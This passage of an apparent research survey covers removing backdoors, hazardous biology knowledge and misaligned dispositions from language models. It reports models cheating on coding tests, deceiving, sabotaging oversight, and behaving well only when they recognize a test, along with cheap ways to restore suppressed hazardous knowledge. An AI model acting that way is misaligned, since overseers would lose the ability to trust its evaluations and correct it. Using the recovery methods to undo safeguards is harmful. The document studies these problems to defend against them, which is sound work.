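A NEEDLE-style edit is the best choice for a known trigger, and it should use prompts from every kind of task in which the backdoor works. If the trigger is a fixed string, the developer should also search for it in the training data before the next training run. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted may work better for a backdoor that makes the model refuse. It left the refusal backdoors in both models working only 0.5 percent of the time, although it weakened refusals of harmful requests more than NEEDLE did. After either correction, the developer should briefly train a copy of the model on unrelated data to see whether the backdoor returns.

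A developer who doesn't know the trigger should first try to find it, because the methods that use the trigger are far more reliable. A clean scan is only weak evidence of safety, since Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed strings. If the search fails, fine-tuning at a high learning rate may suppress the backdoor, and planting and removing a harmless one may weaken it further, but the developer would have no direct way to confirm that either had worked. If the model has access to sensitive systems, replacing it with one from a trusted source is safer. Retraining on the same data is risky because a few poisoned examples that escape the search could be enough to create the backdoor again. According to work that Bouger and colleagues cite, the number needed hardly grows with the size of the model.

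With an inferred trigger, the cause is the fine-tuning data as a whole. The developer usually still has the model from before that fine-tuning, so the simplest correction is to go back to it and fine-tune it again on different data. The new data should include good behavior in situations where the model might extend the pattern, such as other years or, after the fish recipes, conversations about the sea. The political experiment suggests that a few examples can have a broad effect if they resemble the trigger condition. The 10,000 harmless conversations in the study by Dubiński and colleagues were not enough, probably because few resembled the code on which the model had learned to misbehave.

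## Hazardous knowledge

Dangerous scientific knowledge comes from thousands of ordinary papers and textbooks, unlike a backdoor, which is usually a single rule that someone added to a model. Most of what a model learns from these sources is useful, so a developer has to decide how much to remove. The model may still be able to infer some of the removed knowledge from what remains.

### Facts that follow from other facts

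Hazardous knowledge combines isolated facts with concepts and procedures from ordinary science. A particular measurement may appear in only one or two papers, so a model has to memorize it. General laboratory methods appear in thousands of documents, and a model that has learned them can apply them to new problems. Hazardous knowledge therefore falls between the memorized and generalized ends of the scale. The curvature edit for verbatim leaks damaged obscure facts far more than common ones, so models may also store the two parts differently.

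A harmless example from sport shows how a removed fact can return. Suppose a developer removes from a model the fact that a certain athlete plays basketball. The model still contains the facts that she is a point guard and that her team belongs to a basketball league, and it can infer her sport from either one. The developer could delete those facts too, but the model needs some of them to answer questions about other players.

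Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran into a version of this problem in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, when they trained models to say that every basketball player in a dataset played golf. They then retrained the models on the true sport of half the players, and the models easily got the other half right too. A model that learns that half of a group plays basketball can guess that the rest do too, so the test could not show whether the models had recovered the facts or inferred them.

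Scientific models can also infer some of the knowledge that a developer tries to remove from their training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of protein sequences with and without viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral proteins improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with a wide margin of error from 13 to 60 percent. The filtered models must have learned this from the proteins of other organisms, some of which resemble viral proteins.

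Most tests of hazardous knowledge in language models use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on harmless facts from subjects related to biological weapons. *GROM* (2026) describes it as a test of suppressing a capability rather than removing memorized content. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, supplement the exam with attempts to extract the supposedly removed information and with harmless questions close to the forbidden subject.

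### Finding where a model looks up a fact

Isolated facts are the best candidates for localized editing. Guo and colleagues use an account in which a model recalls a fact in two stages. Feed-forward blocks first look up information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and add it to the internal representation of the name. Later components extract the relevant part and turn it into the next word.

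Many search methods look for the components with the greatest effect on the output. These methods tend to find the extraction stage, which acts directly on the answer. Guo and colleagues searched for the lookup stage in two ways:

- For sports facts, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal activity after each layer. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.
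- For more varied facts, the answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn. They first found the components that affect the answer directly, then the feed-forward blocks that affect it through those components.

They fine-tuned only the lookup blocks, training the models to give a new, false answer for the chosen facts, keep the right answer for other facts, and still predict ordinary text well. They tried this on three models with seven to nine billion weights, changing 16 or 64 facts at a time.

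The edits to individual athletes carried over to multiple-choice questions only when the researchers had edited the lookup blocks. The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The athletes were a random mix from three sports, so knowing the first half's sports gave little help in guessing the second half's. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the forgotten answers after edits chosen by their effect on the output, compared with about 20 percent after lookup edits. Probes showed that recovery was higher after the output-based edits because the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly.

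The relearning comparison depends on this one task. With the more varied facts, retraining on one half recovered nothing from the other half under any method, so the test could not rank the methods.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that ordinary fine-tuning also leaves stored facts in place. The researchers used two fine-tuning methods to make two models with seven billion weights unlearn well-known concepts, then restored parts of the original models. They measured recovery as

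recovery = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring),

where the error is the difference from the original model's predictions. Restoring the vectors that feed-forward neurons contribute, which are thought to hold the facts, gave a recovery below 0.001. Restoring how active those neurons were, together with the output of the attention components, gave more than 0.9. Fine-tuning had changed how the models retrieved the facts and had hardly touched the facts themselves.

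### Whether the location matters

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) question whether finding where a model stores knowledge helps a developer remove it. They compared three methods for locating the knowledge with a random choice of the same number of feed-forward vectors, and unlearning worked better in the random set.

The searches might have found the wrong places, so Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they knew the right one. They trained a model on 90 percent of a set of questions and answers about invented authors, then taught it the remaining 10 percent while allowing only a randomly chosen tenth of the feed-forward vectors to change. They then applied four unlearning methods either to that tenth or to a different one. In two models, the results for the two tenths differed by no more than chance would produce. The other tenth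 also did about as well when they trained each layer to imitate a model that had never seen the facts.

This is good evidence that a developer can stop a model from giving an answer by changing any of several places in it, but weaker evidence that doing so removes the knowledge. Lee and colleagues scored the balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge, while the advantage Guo and colleagues found appeared when they changed the question format or retrained the model. If most unlearning methods only interfere with retrieval, as Hong and colleagues found, the interference could work from many places. The planted facts were also in random positions, which may not resemble how pretraining stores facts.

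Editing methods can also replace a fact with a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five such methods with standard unlearning. The table gives some results for Llama-2-7B, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct answer. A good method scores low on facts to forget and high on facts to keep. Gradient difference, like NegGrad+, combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on what should be kept.

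| Method | Pretrained facts to forget | Pretrained facts to keep | Fine-tuned facts to forget | Fine-tuned facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| ROME (editing) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WISE (editing) | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge, and it did best on facts from pretraining. On facts the researchers added by fine-tuning, it damaged much of the knowledge the model should have kept. *GROM* also reports that editing methods reached a substantially worse balance than unlearning methods on invented authors, which models learn through fine-tuning. Hazardous facts usually come from pretraining, so the left half of the table is more relevant to them.

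ROME, an older editing method, ruined the model when used to change 40 facts one after another. Li and colleagues avoided this by combining several questions into one and pairing it with a single refusal. This works for unlearning because many questions can share the reply "I don't know". But a model trained to give this reply may still contain the fact, and a whole field of knowledge has far more than 40 facts.

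### Misdirecting a whole subject

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) needs only a collection of texts on the subject, so the developer doesn't have to list facts. RMU fine-tunes the model with two losses at one chosen layer:

L_forget = ‖a′(x) − c·u‖² for hazardous texts x,

L_retain = ‖a′(x) − a(x)‖² for harmless texts x.

Here a(x) is the layer's activity in the original model and a′(x) is its activity in the model under training. The vector u is a random direction, fixed at the start, and c is a large number. The forget loss pushes the activity on hazardous material toward a meaningless pattern, which makes the later layers produce gibberish. The retain loss keeps the activity on other material as it was.

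Much of the effect is shallow. Someone with both sets of weights can estimate u by comparing the two models' activity on hazardous prompts, then stop the changed model from adding anything in that direction. The model then writes coherently again and regains much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge.

Relearning tests lead to the same conclusion, and they can be run without knowing how the method works. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia and counted the further training steps each needed to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model. The model treated with RMU needed 50 steps, and a model trained without the biology articles needed 325. The RMU model relearned faster because it mostly had to regain access to knowledge that had been suppressed rather than removed, while the filtered model had to learn the subject.

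Other unlearning methods show the same weakness. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a model with seven billion weights scored 26 percent on WMDP-Bio after unlearning with NPO, about the same as guessing. Training it for three passes through a small set of hazardous texts raised the score to 51 percent. With 60 such texts, the score reached 63 percent, while a version hardened against relearning reached only 36 percent.

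A developer can therefore learn little from a low score before relearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compares models trained to be bad at medicine. One training setting raised a model's error on medical text by 25.2, while another raised it by 8.1. The model with the larger increase relearned medicine faster, and nearly all of its extra error disappeared within the first few steps.

### Training on filtered data

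Developers can also filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. The first stage searches each document for terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, stay in the training data, and a small classifier evaluates the rest. The filter added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

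They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8 percent of the data. When the models had to rate each WMDP-Bio answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. Filtering still removes a lot of harmless science. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier finds 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

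The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on hazardous biology for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, even though the model could learn nothing about weapons from them. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. This is strong evidence that circuit breaking suppresses knowledge and that filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

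Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered about as readily as unfiltered ones, because they had learned enough general science to understand the passage. Circuit breaking blocked these answers, so the two methods complement each other. Fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage defeated every defense tested.

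Ten thousand steps is also a small obstacle for anyone with computing experience. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time for an attacker who already had suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting those texts to be harder, since the WMDP data and exams cost more than $200,000 to make.

For the protein models, the sequences are much easier to get. Fine-tuning on the missing viral families restored nearly all the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. Before that, filtering had almost no effect on other proteins, and its effect on viral proteins increased with model size. But most of the loss in the largest model came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none, so an average can make a filter look more thorough than it is.

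### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents from training data discards the harmless parts of hazardous texts and misses hazardous fragments in harmless ones. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) use this case to argue that models can learn a subject from fragments. They filter individual tokens, either by skipping them when calculating the error or by replacing them with a blank.

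The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the related subject the models should retain. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need only about one thirtieth of the usual compute to match a document-filtered model on medical text, and about one seven-thousandth to match a token-filtered model. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also harmed biology ability less than document filtering did.

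The largest models scored at about chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so a model doesn't need knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. A weak classifier could still work well if the researchers set it to flag more text, though this removed more harmless material.

### Selective gradient masking

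Filtering has the same weakness as retraining on data with undiscovered errors, because the model learns normally from every hazardous document that the filter misses. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, is designed to collect those documents' effects in the weights reserved for the hazardous subject.

They first tested it on a model with 64 million weights that read children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. They then removed the labels from some of the Spanish stories, so that these could change any weight, and deleted the reserved part after training. In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text had no label. The remaining model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the share that leaked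 into the rest of the network was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 percent,

where the denominator is the number of unlabeled Spanish tokens. With filtering, the share would be 100 percent. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

The labeled stories seem to make this possible. Once the reserved weights have learned some Spanish, an unlabeled Spanish story activates them, and most of the resulting change happens in those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring gradients on unlabeled text. In the reserved weights, the gradients were much stronger for Spanish than for English.

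The second test, which was closer to a real subject, used a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the text, and masking reserved a small part of the model for it. The test compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Relearning biology took 13 million tokens after RMU, 85 million after weak filtering, and 92 million after either strict filtering or masking.

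Masking also preserved more knowledge of related fields than the strict filter did. The masked model's error on medicine, chemistry and environmental science fell between those of the two filtered models, while its error on biology was higher than both. It had learned from the medical articles but picked up less of the biology in them.

### Why masking works for a subject

Strict gradient masking failed when Ghosal and colleagues used it to isolate repeated stories. Three differences help explain why it can isolate knowledge of a subject.

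Most importantly, Shilov and colleagues switch off the reserved weights during training on safe text, which prevents the co-adaptation that made the strict version fail.

The goals also differ. A developer who isolates one story wants to remove its exact words but keep the grammar and vocabulary it teaches. If everything the model learns from the story is confined to removable neurons, deleting them also removes the grammar and vocabulary. When the target is biology, the developer is willing to lose the specialist vocabulary and concepts along with the facts. The general weights can still learn English from the other 96 percent of Wikipedia, whereas the repeated stories made up about 39 percent of the TinyStories training examples.

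Finally, documents on one subject have a lot in common, so what the reserved weights learn from one biology article helps them predict the next, labeled or not. Memorized sequences share little with each other except ordinary language, which the general weights already handle. Shared patterns, which let a backdoor survive example-tied dropout, therefore help masking, provided the developer can label enough examples of them.

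### Larger models and stronger resistance

Several studies from the second half of 2026 extend these methods. Roland and colleagues add a separate small module for each restricted subject, so that one training run can produce versions of a model with different permissions. A model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. About half the training batches on these subjects could also change the general weights, which improved learning but kept the restricted knowledge less separate.

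Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as training on filtered data, and the model relearned the subject more slowly than after ordinary unlearning. When only some of the data had labels, deleting modules worked far better than filtering. The comparison with filtering held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which is the best evidence so far that isolation training can work beyond very small models. However, the relearning test used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

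Jin and colleagues use a mixture-of-experts design for a model that has finished pretraining. In this design, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts. They add new experts and train them only on hazardous texts, while training the original experts only on general texts. The original experts still hold hazardous knowledge at first, but it should decay because nothing reinforces it. The attention components and other shared parts don't change, so anything hazardous in them would stay.

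Glarou and Jaggi combine filtering with suppression during pretraining. They removed the most medical 20 percent of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical part of the removed text. The table shows results for models with about one billion weights. The middle columns give the increase in error on exam questions relative to an unfiltered model, and the last column gives the number of medical tokens needed to match that model on medical papers.

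| Method | Medicine | Biology | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

RMU did the most damage to medical knowledge and added little resistance to relearning. Relearning took 20 times as many tokens after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone, and suppression damaged biology knowledge less than RMU or token filtering did. In the smallest model, with 113 million weights, relearning took only three times as many tokens as after filtering, and suppression harmed biology knowledge more than any other method did.

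The suppressed model learned medicine more slowly than a model that had seen very little of it. Removal can't explain this, since a model should relearn a perfectly removed subject as fast as it would learn a new one. Training must have made the subject harder to learn, possibly by changing how the model organizes related knowledge.

Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the pretraining total, and Glarou and Jaggi report that every method they tried eventually failed. The totals are also far lower than the 92 million tokens in the Wikipedia experiment. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so the others may have matched it on medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written. Token counts are useful for comparing methods within a study, but not across studies.

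### An isolated fact or a whole field

A lookup edit is a reasonable choice for an isolated fact in a model whose weights the developer controls. The developer should first check whether the model could infer the fact from others it will keep. If it could, an edit will remove only one way of reaching the answer, and restricting who can ask is likely to work better. Otherwise, the developer should test the edit with reworded and multiple-choice questions, then retrain a copy of the edited model on half of the edited facts and check whether the others return. AlphaEdit is worth trying on facts from pretraining, but the published comparison covers only tens of facts and does not show that AlphaEdit removes them.

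The best tools for keeping a field of knowledge out of a model work during pretraining. Document filtering is the simplest and has the strongest evidence at the largest scale. Token filtering is better when preserving the neighboring science matters a great deal and the developer can label text precisely. Masking or separate modules are better when many hazardous documents are unlabeled, or when trusted users such as vaccine researchers need a version that keeps the knowledge. Suppression during pretraining is a promising addition to filtering, but so far the only evidence is for medical knowledge in models with up to about one billion weights.

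If a developer already has a model and runs it as a service, RMU or circuit breaking can add protection alongside filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Neither method is enough for a model whose weights anyone can download. In that case, the developer should retrain on filtered data or keep the weights private. Even a model trained on filtered data needs limits on its search tools, because it can use hazardous documents it finds.

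These recommendations rest on experiments with models far smaller than the leading ones. It is encouraging that filtering had a larger effect in bigger models and that masking leaked less. But a more capable model may also learn more from each document that a filter misses, and infer more from the science that remains in its training data. None of the experiments tested a model that could carry out a long scientific investigation, so we don't know how much of a missing field such a model could reconstruct.

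## Misaligned dispositions

Filters can keep knowledge of virology out of a model because documents about virology are recognizable. Deception has no comparable set of documents. A model learns what lying is from novels, court reports and advice on avoiding fraud, and it can read all of these and still be honest. In a deceptive model, a developer wants to change the disposition to deceive.

### Whether a model can memorize a disposition

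Strictly speaking, a model can't memorize a misaligned disposition, because a memorized behavior depends on one or a few training examples, while a disposition also appears in situations that training never included. A model can memorize single acts of misconduct, such as one particular false answer, but correcting those is much like correcting a wrong label.

Narrow and broad generalization are harder to tell apart. Suppose two models learn from coding tasks in which rewriting the tests earns as much reward as fixing the program. The first model cheats on new coding tasks but is honest elsewhere. The second also lies to shoppers about a product's faults. Both models have generalized, but the second has done so more broadly. The C-score, which measures how well a model can learn an example from the others, would be high for the cheating examples in both cases because they resemble each other.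 A developer has to test the models on tasks unlike the ones in training to tell them apart.

Real models can fall between these two cases. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to cheat on real coding problems. The models gave no malicious answers in the main misalignment test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A developer who ran only the main test would have concluded that the cheating had not spread to other behavior.

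### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case of narrow training with broad effects is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new coding tasks. It also sometimes responded to harmless questions unrelated to code by praising Nazi ideology, giving illegal advice or asserting that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

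The choice of questions affects these rates. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked the eight questions after seeing interesting results, and that GPT-4o's rate was only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Other kinds of narrow training have the same effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten quick ways to get money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

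The effect differs from a loss of safety training. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests comply with them but don't show the same broad misconduct, while the insecure-code models usually still refuse. There is also no passage to delete, because none of the 6,000 examples mentions Nazis or enslaving humans. Leaving out any one example would presumably change nothing.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

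Researchers have proposed four main explanations, each of which suggests a different correction.

According to the first, the model already contains a bad character, and fine-tuning makes it more active. Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then added each one's direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to text that quotes morally questionable people, so they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers. Making a reckless one more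 active is an easy way to produce insecure code, but it also changes the model's answers on other subjects.

Betley and colleagues emphasize the intent that the training examples imply. They trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. Later results weaken this evidence. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the test questions also mentioned preparing material for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent. At least in GPT-4.1, the stated purpose had apparently made the misalignment conditional on similar wording.

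A third explanation needs neither a character nor an intention. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misconduct spreads to prompts that the model represents in a similar way to its training data. For each test prompt x, they measured

d(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), ā),

where a(x) is the internal activity that the prompt produces before fine-tuning, and ā is the average activity for the fine-tuning prompts. The smaller this distance, the more misaligned the model's answers were after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Format mattered too, as one would expect if similarity drives the effect. Putting the same bad content in the form of code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half. In three of the four datasets, however, the closer prompts were also the more open-ended ones, which leave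 more room for a harmful answer.

Li and colleagues also tested the persona explanation by instructing models to be evil. If fine-tuning switched on the same character, the fine-tuned and instructed models should misbehave on the same prompts, but they didn't. The average correlation with distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with the evil instruction. This counts against a complete change of character, but a persona feature that some prompts activate more than others would fit both results.

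The last explanation is that training should produce general misalignment if it continues for long enough. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes the argument, general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehaving on one task alone, and it fits the training data with less error. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning on insecure code and compared them with models trained on secure code, using unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Of 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and three more in one of the two. The misalignment usually appeared late. On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task at the last saved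 point before it emerged.

That suggests stopping early, but the evidence is mixed. Betley and colleagues found that a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, kept improving at coding while its misalignment grew, so they doubted that early stopping would help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment from risky financial advice generally increased as the training error fell, and that changing the learning schedule did not prevent it. Schreiber and Goldstein also found task learning and misalignment harder to separate when the training subject was medicine. Bad medical advice is close to general harmfulness, so a model may learn little of the task before it becomes harmful.

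The steering experiments are the strongest evidence here, because changing the feature directly also changed the behavior. The distance results explain why a misaligned model still answers many questions normally, which a persona alone does not explain. If both explanations are right, a correction that weakens the persona could have broad effects, but it would need testing on prompts close to the original bad data.

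### Correcting misalignment with good examples

Reversing emergent misalignment seems to be as easy as causing it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 secure examples reduced misaligned answers almost to zero. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. Unlike a backdoor, the misaligned behavior appeared in ordinary conversation, so training on ordinary good answers counteracted it.

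The health advice may have only suppressed the problem. The model trained on it was more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code, which suggests that it had kept what it originally learned. Some other kinds of unwanted behavior had not returned to their starting levels after 180 training steps. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not correct other forms of misalignment.

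*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a doubt about how quickly such corrections work. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to realign a misaligned model, but mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the same model. These results show that a quick correction can depend on a superficial property of the data, and that a corrected model may remain easy to misalign. They don't show that OpenAI's result has the same flaw, because the difference in length was in answers the researchers had written themselves.

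Dubiński and colleagues checked more directly whether the misconduct had gone, using a Python-format test on models trained on insecure code. After 10,000 harmless conversations, far more than the 120 examples in OpenAI's experiment, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time in that format, about ten times the rate on standard questions. The rate is low and the harmless data clearly helped, but the gap between the two formats shows that some of the disposition survived in contexts resembling the original training.

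Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more of the misalignment. After training on a mixture that was 90 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave fewer than 0.4 percent misaligned answers to the standard questions but 25 percent with the Python format. The harmless conversations had taught the model to behave well in conversation, but it still followed what it had learned from the insecure code when something looked like code.

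Inoculation prompting follows from the idea that implied intent causes the problem. During training on bad examples, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction then explains the misconduct, so training has less effect on how the model behaves without it. This reduced misalignment on standard tests, but GPT-4.1 models trained this way became misaligned again under seemingly harmless instructions, including one to be direct and honest. In a milder experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions. When the false answers in the training data came from GPT-4.1 itself instead of another model, only the exact training instruction still produced misalignment, in 11.6 percent of answers. Inoculation may therefore work better when a model learns from its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement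 learning.

Early stopping can also hide misconduct. Under prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped DeepSeek model behaved no worse than a model trained on secure code, but their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that suggests robbing a bank is evidently not hiding anything from its testers. A model that deceives strategically might, and then a test measures two things at once. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations that give it the opportunity, recognizes 90 percent of tests, and always behaves well when it recognizes one. The share of tests in which it misbehaves is

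0.10 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.01, or 1 percent.

If corrective training had only taught the model to recognize tests, the measured rate of unwanted behavior would have fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the model's behavior with real users stayed the same.

The researchers tried to study this problem with the Gemma model that gave conservative answers only to conservative users. They distinguish three possible results of training a model against its own misconduct. It may behave better in general, it may become more cautious because it suspects that every opportunity to misbehave is a trap, or it may get better at telling traps from real opportunities. Only the last would make the training counterproductive, and they found little sign of it. When they trained the model to give liberal answers to 16 clearly conservative users, it gave liberal answers to about 76 percent of other conservative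 users. Its answers to liberal users became less liberal, and after the first few steps it treated both groups alike. The model had apparently lost some of its tendency to flatter, rather than just becoming more liberal.

The result is encouraging, but a four-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions has little ability to work out what its trainers are doing. Larger models already recognize some tests, and this affects the results. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, and separate work by Anthropic, in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its misbehavior. Part of the earlier good behavior had therefore depended on that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model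 because the model mentioned being tested so often.

A model's comments about tests are an imperfect guide to how much tests affect its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model could therefore mention tests often and be harmless, or adjust its behavior without mentioning them.

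Developers with access to a model's internal activity can suppress the signals that it recognizes a test, then test it again, as in the Anthropic work. They can also build tests from real conversations, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Neither step proves that a disposition is gone. But if the model misbehaves more when it is less aware of being tested, the developer knows that the correction was less effective than it had appeared.

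### Interventions on internal directions

If a persona feature drives misalignment, a developer might remove it from the model instead of training against its effects. The most detailed test so far comes from July 2026. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, began with an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-14B and looked for the representation of a reckless speaker before any bad training had taken place:

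1. The model writes an answer to a question without special instructions.
2. It then reads that answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful.
3. The words are identical, so any difference in internal activity must come from what the model believes about the speaker. Nadaf collected these differences for many answers and kept the four main directions, which together form a subspace.

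Nadaf did this separately for four subjects, including code and sports. The four subspaces overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would, which suggests the model uses much the same representation of recklessness whatever the subject.

Next came fine-tuning on bad advice. At every step, the program removed the subspace from the model's internal activity h:

h′ = h − UUᵀh,

where the columns of U are the subspace's directions. In a separate run, the program applied the same operation to the gradients of the weights that write into this activity, so that training could not change what those weights add along U.

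| Operation during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona subspace from activity | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size from activity | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Remove the persona subspace from weight gradients | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. This result and the first row of the table are together good evidence for the persona explanation in this model.

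The failure on gradients shows that knowing a direction in a model's activity helps little in choosing which weights to change. Even when a weight matrix can't change what it writes along U, earlier layers can change its inputs, so the activity along U can still grow. The two operations also ran in slightly different training setups, so each result is best read against its own comparison run.

Removing the subspace had a large side effect. The model's score for giving the bad advice it was being trained to give fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the operation removed misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all. A model without that ability might be poor at writing fiction or at warning people about fraud.

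Corrections after fine-tuning did much worse. Removing the subspace from a finished misaligned model's activations while it answered reduced misalignment by only 36 percent. Three edits to the weights failed. One subtracted the persona part of the change from fine-tuning, which was just 0.3 percent of that change. Another altered the weights so that they would no longer write along the subspace. Nadaf then added increasing doses of the persona direction to this edited model, and its preference for misaligned answers returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. About 97 percent of the subspace had formed again in the space the edit had cleared. This dose test serves the same purpose as a relearning test but needs no training, and its result suggests suppression.

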